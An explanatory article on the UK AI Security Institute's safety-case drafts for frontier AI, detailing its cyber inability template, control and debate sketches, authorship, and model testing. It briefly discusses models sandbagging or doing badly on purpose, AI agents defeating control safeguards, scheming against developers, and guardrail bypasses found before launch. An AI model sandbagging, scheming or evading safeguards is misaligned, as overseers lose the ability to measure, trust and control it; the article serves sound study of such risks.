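# How the UK AI Security Institute drafts safety cases for frontier AI, and which assumptions its drafts expose

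## What a safety case is, and what kind of body the institute is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear energy, aviation and the railways. Since 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, has worked on adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its staff and their co-authors have drafted an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to add much to cyber risk, and another that a model trained through debates is honest enough to carry out AI research inside a company. They have also drafted an argument about safeguards with Redwood Research, a group that works on containing AI systems their developers cannot trust. Developers are meant to fill in these drafts or build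 on them, and none covers a product on sale. Writing the arguments out made explicit many assumptions that a developer might otherwise take for granted, and those assumptions are the main reason to read the drafts closely.

### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

*Safety cases at AISI*, the 2024 post that set out the AI Security Institute's plan for safety cases, takes its definition of the term from Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard. Under the standard, a safety case uses a body of evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for one application in one environment. The limit to one application and environment matters a good deal for AI. A developer might argue convincingly that a model is safe behind a web interface that staff monitor and can switch off. That argument no longer applies if the developer publishes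 the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall it.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In their made-up example, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The evidence is the tests, audits and expert opinion the developer has gathered, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The argument is the most important part, because neither a list of passed tests nor proof that the developer followed good practice explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to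 persuade them otherwise.

Many AI companies already have safety frameworks, which are easy to confuse with safety cases. A framework is a company-wide policy. It might commit the company to extra safeguards once any of its models passes some threshold of dangerous ability. A safety case concerns one system, and it has to justify the threshold and show that the system falls below it.

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did little to make companies examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so. In most industries that use them, the duty holder (the organisation legally responsible for the system) writes the case and a regulator judges it. According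 to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance on the procedure, regulators now rely on safety cases in almost all highly complex industries. Work on a military safety case begins when the equipment is still a concept and continues throughout its service. Where an outside regulator has to approve the equipment, the file includes the evidence the project submitted and the regulator's response.

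*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, has developers supply the case and evaluators, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, assess it. The institute's drafts don't quite fit that arrangement, because a government body has helped to write arguments that a company would normally write for government to read.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. The institute's cyber and debate drafts both use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the cyber draft, uses CAE instead of Goal Structuring Notation because CAE's visual syntax is simpler for newcomers. A claim is a statement about the world. An argument breaks a claim into narrower ones, and the author repeats this step until evidence can support each remaining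 claim directly. Here is a simplified example, assembled from the kinds of parts the two drafts use.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. |
| Narrower claim | The model cannot help a novice find flaws in software. |
| Narrower claim | The model cannot help a novice exploit flaws in software. |
| Side-claim | Nothing else the model could do for an attacker matters much. |
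| Testable claim | The model fails a set of flaw-finding exercises. |
| Evidence | The model's scores on the exercises. |
| Defeater | The testers gave the model worse tools than a real attacker would. |

The top claim is too broad for any test to settle, so the writer splits it into a claim about finding flaws and a claim about exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues call this step decomposition. The split works only if the two claims cover everything dangerous, so the writer adds a side-claim, which is a claim that a step in the argument is adequate. Even if every risk is covered, several risks that are each acceptable alone could add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to one of their own examples that they presume this does not happen.

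The step from "cannot help a novice find flaws" to "fails a set of exercises" is of a different kind, called substitution. The author replaces a claim about real software, which is hard to test safely, with a claim about something similar that testers can measure. This step needs its own side-claim, that the exercises and test conditions resemble real ones. A sceptic can accept every score in the diagram and still reject its conclusion by denying either side-claim.

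A defeater is a statement that, if true, would break or weaken part of the argument. The one in the table is that a model that fails with poor tools might succeed with good ones, which would weaken the inference from the scores even if the scores are correct. Authors include defeaters in the diagram so that a developer has to answer them, for example by repeating the test with better tools or showing that tools make little difference. Goemans and colleagues also mark some claims as out of scope, meaning that a full safety case would need them but the draft does not argue for them.

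### Templates and sketches

The institute calls its unfinished safety cases templates or sketches. A template is a reusable argument that a developer fills in for a particular model. The cyber draft is a template that lays out the steps from the overall claim down to test results, and the developer supplies the threats, tests and scores. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one hypothetical system, and it marks which evidence is missing.

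*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific the guesses can get. It describes a hypothetical AI research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent questions, and it works for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, doing what would take a person one to two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that some of the techniques the argument needs do not exist yet, and they do not think anyone could build a strong safety argument on the sketch today. The sketch helps readers see how the pieces would fit together and which missing piece matters most.

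In its 2024 post, the AI Security Institute said it wanted both templates and sketches because it expected the mixture to give breadth and depth. It explained that readers can find flaws in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument, but the guessed details make a sketch less widely applicable than a template. For instance, a case for containing a dangerous model might depend on a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker and try to break the safeguards. The result means little until the author specifies the safeguards and whether the red team may try again after a failure. The institute also held that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

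The labels are looser in practice than this suggests. Goemans and colleagues describe their template as "sketching a safety case". The distinction still helps in judging criticism, because a wrong guess about a datacentre can invalidate one version of a sketch and leave the reasoning intact, whereas a fault in a template affects every developer who fills it in.

### Inability, control and alignment

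Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for an AI system's safety by why a catastrophe would not happen. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system would prevent the harm even if the system or its user were trying to cause it. An alignment argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues call this last kind "trustworthiness"; the debate sketch calls it "alignment". Their fourth category, deference, would apply once AI advisers are credible enough to vouch for other AI systems.

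The institute's cyber template makes an inability argument, its sketch written with Redwood Research makes a control argument, and its debate sketch makes an alignment argument.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in that order as systems grow more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on AI systems that might manipulate the staff of the company running them, explains why. Inability and control arguments, unlike alignment arguments, work only while the system's abilities stay below some threshold. This is obvious for inability arguments. It is also true of control arguments because they rely on the red team having found attacks at least as good as any the system could devise, which becomes hard to defend once the system is as capable as the experts on the team.

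This kind of argument has worse problems with evidence, though. Testers can watch a model behave well in thousands of situations and still miss the rare input that makes it misbehave, or people may use it in ways the tests never covered. Clymer and colleagues thought that justifying the safety of advanced systems this way would probably need fundamental research advances. Inability is by far the simplest case to make, but it is also the first to stop holding as models become more capable. In 2024 developers relied on it for most of their assurances, often without spelling the argument out.

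### The institute and its powers

The British government launched the institute in November 2023, during the first global AI Safety Summit, under the name AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, carry out safety research and help companies, governments and researchers share information. The institute "is not a regulator", according to the paper, and would not declare any system safe or bear responsibility for decisions to release one.

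The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Later that month Peter Kyle, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere in his department. He also said that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so alignment research stayed within the institute's remit.

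The institute began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for the institute under the reorganisation set out in its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Late in November the institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the institute's website, where the page footer still placed the institute in the abolished department.

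Most of the institute's direct dealings with companies come through testing. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) describes the institute's primary role as testing new models before and after release. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it had tested more than 30 by April 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share a model and relies on their goodwill.

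The institute's findings also do not bind anyone. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange in the House of Lords about Fable 5 and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safety guardrails before launch and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before release. It is still an open question whether Parliament should give the institute firmer powers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British policy.

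The institute cannot reject a safety case as an ordinary regulator can, so "regulator-side" describes its drafts only loosely. The term means here that the drafts come, wholly or partly, from the state body that reads developers' evidence and advises government on it. That position still gives the institute some influence. When the government launched it in 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to make sure that AI developers were not "marking their own homework". A developer who fills in the institute's template is working from an outline that the likely reader helped to write.

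## The drafting programme: aims, partners and intended readers

### The August 2024 plan

The AI Security Institute announced its work on safety cases on 23 August 2024. It was already testing models, and it thought tests were still enough to rule out the gravest dangers, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, because the models of 2024 were too weak to cause them. It expected that to change as models improved, so it planned to sketch safety arguments for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of control.

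The institute's stated goal was to "act as a hub for research on safety case sketches". It would write sketches itself and study how to structure them. It would also advise AI companies, civil society groups and research labs that were writing their own, and give them a place to discuss the results. It would red-team sketches informally, by looking for holes in their arguments on paper.

Nobody could write a full safety case for such models in 2024, because it would have had to assume the results of experiments nobody had run or rely on methods nobody had invented. The institute wanted to start anyway because researchers can use a draft with gaps to decide which gaps to work on first. It also expected much of what people learned from drafting to apply to later models, even if the safety methods changed.

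Drafts could also expose disagreements among researchers, who differed on whether capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to contain them and whether people could still supervise a system that knew more than they did. Some thought only mathematical proof would make AI safe enough, while others doubted that proofs could ever cover a frontier model.

The institute also considered the objection that it was too early to start, since AI progress might level off before models became dangerous. It answered that nobody knew whether this would happen, so planning should cover both possibilities. Progress has not levelled off. A May 2026 post listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's blog index, reports that the length of the tasks models could complete alone in one set of cyber tests was doubling every few months.

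The first draft did not follow the plan closely. Goemans and colleagues wrote the cyber template of November 2024 for existing models, and it deals with people misusing them. They chose cyber risk because researchers understood it fairly well. The AI Security Institute called the template a proof of concept in the accompanying post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. A full case would also need evidence about the company, for instance that it has a sound safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right training. The institute asked developers to try the template on real systems and to get in touch if they did.

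### How a draft is meant to reach a decision

In the institute's February 2025 paper *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that safety cases can help companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would not accept. A safety case would then show that a particular model stayed below that level.

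In a companion post on 10 February 2025, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, four of the institute's staff (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describe a loop with three roles. A writer drafts the safety case and sends it to a red team. The red team either returns the draft with feedback or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also return it, or can use it to decide, for example, whether to release the model. A returned draft leads to a new draft, and perhaps to new tests or safeguards, before anyone decides about the model.

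In the loop, different people write the argument, attack it and rely on it, but they need not work for different organisations. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues mention that a developer could send its case to a third party for red-teaming, but they give this as an example of good use, not a requirement. If a company filled all three roles with its own employees, the arrangement would depend on how free the red team was to reject a case that managers wanted approved.

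Their three examples cover decisions of very different sizes:

- A developer checks whether a forthcoming system meets the commitments in its safety framework.
- An engineering team decides whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank, and consults a safety case that its colleagues are still writing.
- An incident team finds that someone has posted a way around a model's safeguards on social media, and looks at the existing safety case to see whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

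In the last two examples, staff use the safety case as a working document. This fits the authors' view that safety cases are, for now, probably most useful for decisions inside companies. They could imagine companies later sharing cases with outsiders and publishing them in some form, as companies already do with model cards, which describe a model and its test results. Four months earlier, Buhl, Sett and colleagues had recommended safety cases more broadly, for both self-regulation by companies and regulation by government. Goemans and colleagues likewise addressed their template to "developers and regulators". But no British regulator had the job of judging frontier AI safety cases, so only developers could make decisions based on them.

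In the post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, so nobody could write full and correct safety cases. They did not know how to word the top claim, which notation suited frontier AI best, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far an argument or a test result would apply beyond the case it came from. They also listed technical questions that kept coming up as they drafted, including whether testers were getting the best performance out of a model and whether future models might do badly on purpose.

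Three months earlier, in a November post, the institute had sounded more confident, saying the cyber template showed "it's possible to write safety cases for current systems". The two statements are compatible because the template covers only part of a case, and only for weak models. But a developer who read only the November post could easily have become too optimistic.

The drafts differ on whether to set a numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues refused to set one, because nobody could reliably measure a frontier model against it and a number would suggest more rigour than the method had. Six months later, in a draft about safeguards against misuse, a different group that included institute staff set its limit as an expected amount of harm and showed how a developer might calculate whether a model stayed under it. The institute has published both, which is reasonable for a research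 programme but leaves companies without an official view on how to state their top claim.

### Who wrote the drafts

When the institute announced the programme, it had already begun working with two frontier AI companies, which it did not name, and several research groups. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, was to work on tests of a model's internal workings. Redwood Research was to work on control. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, was to examine the types of evidence a safety case might use. Another unnamed organisation was to help with automating AI safety research.

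Redwood Research's involvement led to *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (January 2025), in which Korbak, Clymer and colleagues argue that a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company could not defeat the safeguards around it and leak sensitive information. Their argument falls between those of the other two main drafts because it neither rules out dangerous abilities nor depends on the agent's good behaviour.

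*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI assistant that could help people do serious harm if its safeguards failed. A hypothetical developer estimates how much the safeguards slow down a would-be attacker, then uses that estimate to work out how much harm releasing the assistant would add.

The table lists the four drafts and separates the institute's authors from the rest.

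| Date | Draft | Kind of argument | Authors at the institute | Authors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2024 | Cyber template, Goemans and colleagues | Inability | Korbak, Wang, Hilton, Irving | Goemans, Buhl, Schuett (GovAI) |
| January 2025 | Control sketch, Korbak and colleagues | Control | Korbak, Hilton, Irving | Clymer, Shlegeris (Redwood Research) |
| May 2025 | Debate sketch, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | Alignment | Buhl (also GovAI), Pfau (also New York University), Hilton, Irving | None |
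| 23 May 2025 | Misuse example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | Control, applied to human misuse | Kirk, Mai, Davies | Clymer (Redwood Research), Weinbaum (MATS, a research training programme), Zhang (MIT) |

The misuse example counts as a control argument because it relies on safeguards to stop a user who means harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "control" in the same way. The example also illustrates the trade-off between detail and breadth that the institute had described in 2024. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues assume an attacker with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They give the developer a month to respond when risk starts to rise, though they call that figure an arbitrary stand-in. This detail makes it easy for a reader to question whether a month is too long, but a developer worried about a well-funded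 criminal gang would have to redo much of the work.

The institute's share of the writing varies considerably between drafts. The cyber template's lead author, Arthur Goemans, worked at GovAI, as did two of his six co-authors. The other four came from the institute, and according to a footnote, the paper's account of possible attacks drew partly on "input by UK AISI". The institute's web page for the template lists only five authors, omitting Goemans and his GovAI colleague Jonas Schuett but including Marie Buhl, whose only affiliation in the paper is GovAI. The debate sketch is the only one of the four drafts that the institute's staff wrote without outside co-authors. Its four authors, including Buhl, who by then also had a post at the institute, all gave government email addresses.

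The same few people worked on several of these papers. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, co-wrote three of the four drafts and the February 2025 paper. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote two of the drafts, was also lead author on the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into inability, control and other categories. Tomek Korbak of the institute worked with Clymer and others on a separate paper, led by Apollo Research, about AI systems that scheme against their developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) calls the people who write such sketches "the alignment safety case community", and the overlap in names suggests that this community is small. The drafts agree that developers will move from inability arguments to control and then alignment arguments as models improve. This agreement adds little support for that order, because the people who proposed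 it also helped to write the drafts.

Irving was the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed training AI systems through debate, so the debate sketch assesses a technique that one of its authors helped to invent.

### Advice from inside the companies

None of the four drafts lists an author from an AI company, even though two companies were among the first partners. The institute expected that some collaborations would be too sensitive to publish in full. It planned to let people with different kinds of expertise inspect this work, and to publish whatever parts and lessons it could. Companies may therefore have done some work on safety cases that outsiders have never seen.

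Goemans and colleagues thank 23 people for feedback and ideas, without naming their employers. Those thanked include company staff (Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI, and Rohin Shah and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind) and two members of the institute's own leadership, Jade Leung and Nate Burnikell. The list also includes Robin Bloomfield, who came from the older field of safety engineering. He co-wrote the paper on the building blocks of Claims, Arguments, Evidence that the template draws on, and his earlier templates for autonomous vehicles influenced the new template's structure.

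Buhl, Pfau and colleagues thank eight people, including Clymer and Jonah Brown-Cohen. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given shortly before the sketch came out, Pfau (2025) said that Brown-Cohen, who worked at Google DeepMind, was leading work on a new form of debate. The sketch uses that form of debate as its working example, so a researcher at one of the companies that might one day submit such a safety case led the development of the sketch's central method.

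The acknowledgements do not record what the reviewers said or what the authors changed as a result, so readers cannot tell whether a company persuaded the authors to drop or add a demanding requirement. The cyber template does, however, contain points that a company would have little reason to volunteer. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tests that a model does badly on, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

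### What the partners gain, and what it may cost them

Outside co-authors gave the institute expertise it was still recruiting for. Its August 2024 post ended by appealing for machine learning researchers to work on safety cases, and GovAI and Redwood Research already employed people who had thought about the subject. Outside partners may also have made the drafts easier for companies to accept, since a template written by a ministry alone could look like a draft regulation.

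The institute also used the debate sketch to help decide what research to fund. In his talk, Pfau said that his team starts with the claim that a model is safe to use, works down to the narrower claims it depends on, and looks for problems that researchers could tackle separately and in parallel. The team then tries to fund as many attempts at those problems as possible. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that writing the sketch formed the basis of the alignment section in the institute's research agenda of May 2025. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a research fund that had by then reached £27 million. The sketch's unsupported claims are its most useful part for mathematicians or computer scientists looking for a grant.

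The programme gave GovAI a way to put a policy proposal into practice. In October 2024 Buhl, Sett and colleagues, writing for GovAI, called for researchers to sketch safety arguments and find the gaps in them. The cyber template followed a month later under the government's name. Redwood Research's work on control became part of a government programme, alongside work on inability and alignment. Companies whose staff commented on drafts took on no obligation by doing so, and they could learn early which questions the institute thought a safety case should answer and try to influence them.

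Joint drafting harms the institute mainly in its role as a critic. It had offered to look for holes in other people's sketches, but it is poorly placed to give a detached opinion on a control argument when it helped to write the template for such arguments. GovAI and Redwood Research have the same problem. Both are outside government and could criticise its approach to AI safety freely, but that is harder once their own researchers have co-written the documents.

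The institute's dependence on companies is a more serious worry. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for joint security work. It needs this kind of help to do its job and cannot demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute's whole way of working, which relies on seeing models before release, has been under threat. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid asking for more in a template than companies are willing to give. Nothing in the four drafts shows that it held back in this way, and the debate sketch requires evidence that no company can yet produce. The incentive would matter more if a company's ability to release a model ever depended on a template.

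In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the AI Security Institute said it wanted to work with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal technical standards, and was not trying to impose requirements on them. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the gaps in British policy included safety evidence before release and independent verification of companies' safety claims. If Parliament filled those gaps and gave the institute the job of checking the evidence, the institute would be judging some arguments that followed its own outline, parts of which it had written with people whose work it was now supposed to check.

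## The cyber inability template, step by step

A developer using the cyber template starts with the claim that deploying its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and supports it with the model's scores on hacking exercises. Goemans and colleagues divide the argument into three steps: from cyber risk to particular kinds of attack, from those attacks to exercises that stand in for them, and from the exercises to test results. Writing out the argument shows how much else must be true for a low score to count as evidence of safety.

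### From overall safety to known attacks

The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy all things considered, is out of scope. Below it, the developer divides the dangers into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and writes a safety case for each. The side-claim is that the list includes every major domain and that the risks are still acceptable when added together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support it mainly with assessments by outsiders, including government bodies. They also suggest standard engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail.

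The template does not define "unacceptable" risk. It assumes that somebody else has decided how much risk is tolerable given the model's benefits, so the benefits appear nowhere in the argument. The AI Security Institute did not propose a threshold either, and pointed out that governments had agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds together. In practice, the template's lower levels define risk as unacceptable if the model raises an attacker from one level of skill to the next. A developer who accepts the template accepts that definition too, although nobody has argued that it marks the right amount of risk.

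The next step divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use techniques that people understand well and already see in use, so a developer can list them and test whether the model helps with them. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer therefore offers evidence that it would notice them and react:

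- It monitors the model, the products built on it and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from specialist firms and government.
- It has a written procedure for revising the safety case when the threats change.
- It has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

This evidence is about the developer's reactions, so half of the split does not rest on the model's inability. Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to this evidence. Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, especially if it has published the model's weights, and the developer has strong reasons to keep its product on the market. They leave both for a full safety case to address.

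Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in this part of the template with invented deadlines. Their hypothetical developer detects a new type of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more, and takes the model offline within another day. The total is seven days if no time passes between the steps. They then needed a claim that a novel attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in a week, and based it on the record of past attacks. They doubted the first deadline because attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited flaws unnoticed for long periods. Their defeater for the last deadline was evidence that the company would not follow its own emergency procedure under pressure. A successful drill cannot settle whether it would, because that depends on the company's culture and management, which the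 institute left out of the template.

The side-claim for this split is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues say it needs no evidence because the two categories are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. They define novel attacks as future ones that use speculative AI abilities and currently unknown methods. A technique that academics have published but no criminal has tried fits neither category, because it is neither in current use nor unknown. They could close the gap by defining every attack that is not conventional as novel, but the developer's monitoring would then have to deal with a larger and more varied set of threats.

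### Risk models and the easiest-first rule

The developer next breaks conventional attacks down into risk models. Each combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, the threat actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. The harm comes from finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as a power or water company. The attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks.

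Goemans and colleagues rank threat actors in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state that may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier above the technical non-expert, has one to three years of professional experience or is an opportunistic criminal of similar ability. Under the template, a model gives "uplift" only if it enables an attacker to perform like someone in a higher tier. Enabling a non-expert to launch a hundred crude attacks in the time one used to take would not count. Goemans and colleagues recognise this problem and call for a definition that includes the number and scale of attacks. They also say that later work may need to cover AI systems that attack on their own initiative.

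A full list of risk models would be very long, because any of the seven actors might use any method against any target. To keep the work manageable, the developer follows the easiest-first rule, identifying the risk models that would be unacceptable and testing at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities. Under the template, an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in harder ones. On this reasoning, a model that cannot help a data analyst find simple flaws will not help a professional find subtle ones, because the harder job includes the skills needed for the easier one.

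This kind of reasoning depends on a condition that Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out in *Declare and Justify*. They argued that failing a test task rules out a dangerous act only if passing the test is necessary for that act. Otherwise, a model might fail the test and still cause the same harm by another route. They thought developers could perhaps justify this assumption for human misuse, given enough knowledge of how attackers work. They did not see how anyone could justify it for AI systems acting autonomously, which might cause harm by methods no human would use.

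Even when a human is in charge, the tasks people find easy are not always the ones AI finds easy. In its work on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, the AI Security Institute notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly. A week after the template appeared, the institute and its American counterpart reported on tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British side used attacker tiers similar to the template's. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 90% of 29 tasks at the non-expert level and 36% of 14 at the apprentice level, so it failed about three of the easier tasks and solved about five of the harder ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved about half of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones. Human difficulty predicted the models' overall scores fairly well but was a poor guide to any single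 task, so a developer who relies on the easiest-first rule should test many easy tasks.

The side-claim at this level is that the developer has chosen the right risk models. The suggested evidence is risk analysis by a recognised authority, or an outside review of the developer's own analysis. The defeater is that governments may keep some attack methods secret, and the suggested remedy is working with the national cybersecurity authority.

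Identifying the easiest risk model is also harder than it looks. A novice attacking a small business would need less skill than a data analyst attacking a power company. A developer who tested only for the power company would have to explain why the risk to the small business was acceptable. Without an agreed limit on acceptable risk, the template offers no way to judge that explanation.

### Exercises that stand in for attacks

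Nobody can safely test whether a model will help break into a real power company, so the developer uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters called the flag. Software can mark these automatically by checking whether the player has found the flag. The example uses one set of exercises on finding flaws and another on exploiting them. The first set ranges from locating a known flaw from a short description to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss.

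The claim at this level is that the model scores below a set threshold on both sets of exercises. Its side-claim, that the exercises and thresholds are adequate, is important enough that the template breaks it down further. The exercises must strongly indicate whether the model could help a non-expert in a realistic setting. The thresholds must separate scores that indicate practical use to an attacker from scores that do not. The template offers no evidence for the last side-claim, which assumes that nothing else about the exercises matters.

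Critics often call exercises of this kind unrealistic. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even the hardest ones test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines. This weakens an inability argument less than one might expect, because a model that cannot manage the separate steps is unlikely to manage the whole sequence. Attacks that skip the tested step are a bigger problem. For example, someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password may never need to find a software flaw. The template puts that attack in another risk model with its own exercises, so a type of attack that no risk model covers would also go untested.

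Setting a threshold is harder than choosing exercises, because it requires knowing how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model's help. The authors prefer experiments in which people of known skill attempt the exercises with only internet search to help them, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals and may work under different constraints. The alternative is to ask experts to estimate the scores. The authors also suggest checking how well people can use test results to predict a model's behaviour in untested conditions. They admit that the lack of reliable data from human trials makes an inability case less credible.

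The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how wide this gap was. Expert reviewers rated the difficulty of 47 tasks, but had results from human competitors for only 15 of them. US AISI and UK AISI could therefore say that a task was at apprentice level, but they reported no score for a typical apprentice on the whole set, which a developer would need to complete the template. UK AISI has also elsewhere described apprentice-level tasks as those for people with less than a year's experience, whereas the template's apprentice has one to three years. A developer who used a score from one scale with the other would set the threshold in the wrong place.

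The institute has since commissioned some of the missing research. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the resulting randomised trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial aimed to measure how much access to AI helps lower-skilled attackers, which a developer has to know to set a threshold for the template's main example.

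Besides the commercial temptation to pick tasks that the model does badly on, the template lists a second defeater for the exercises, which is that an overall score can hide a strength in one area or the combined effect of several skills. It suggests having outsiders review the choice of tasks, or using a common standard for them.

### Running the tests

A developer can run the exercises in several ways. In a human uplift study, people attempt them with the model's help, usually by chatting with it. In a fully automated test, the model works alone as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results. In an automated test with human oversight, a person can give the agent hints or correct its course.

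Goemans and colleagues want more than one set-up because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent more capable than the attacker working with a chatbot. RAND's later *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports this. It reports that both novices and technical users found the harder exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots built on the leading models of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these exercises with AI agents. Models also improved in the meantime, so the switch from chatbots to agents explains only part of the change. Still, a developer who had tested only the chatbot would have had no warning of what an agent could do.

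US AISI and UK AISI give an example of testing with human oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed an apprentice-level exercise that involved gaining an administrator's login through cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. The testers then told it which strategy to use and gave it part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. This is better evidence of inability than the first failure because it rules out that the model needed only a little help from a knowledgeable user. On another exercise, the model made a correct plan once it understood the task but could not carry out the plan.

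The side-claim is that the chosen set-ups match the risk model, and the suggested evidence is expert opinion. None of the template's eight defeaters applies to this step, although a developer could easily leave out a way of using the model that attackers would think of.

The developer then reports the result. In the template's example, the claim is that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline, and the evidence is the scores and a second review of them. Mistakes at this stage can easily make a model look weaker than it is. In the Claude tests, the British team had to repair a faulty programming tool and correct how it gave the model a piece of information, after which the model performed better. The model also sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so staff found those answers by hand and counted them as correct.

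### Getting the model's best performance

The last part of the template deals with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, have the model generate several answers and pick the best, or set several copies to criticise one another's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist that AI Security Institute staff wrote after the template, cites research showing that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power to train it.

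Goemans and colleagues split the claim that testers did this adequately into two claims, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not sandbag (deliberately do badly). They also assume, without evidence, a side-claim that there is no other way to underestimate a model.

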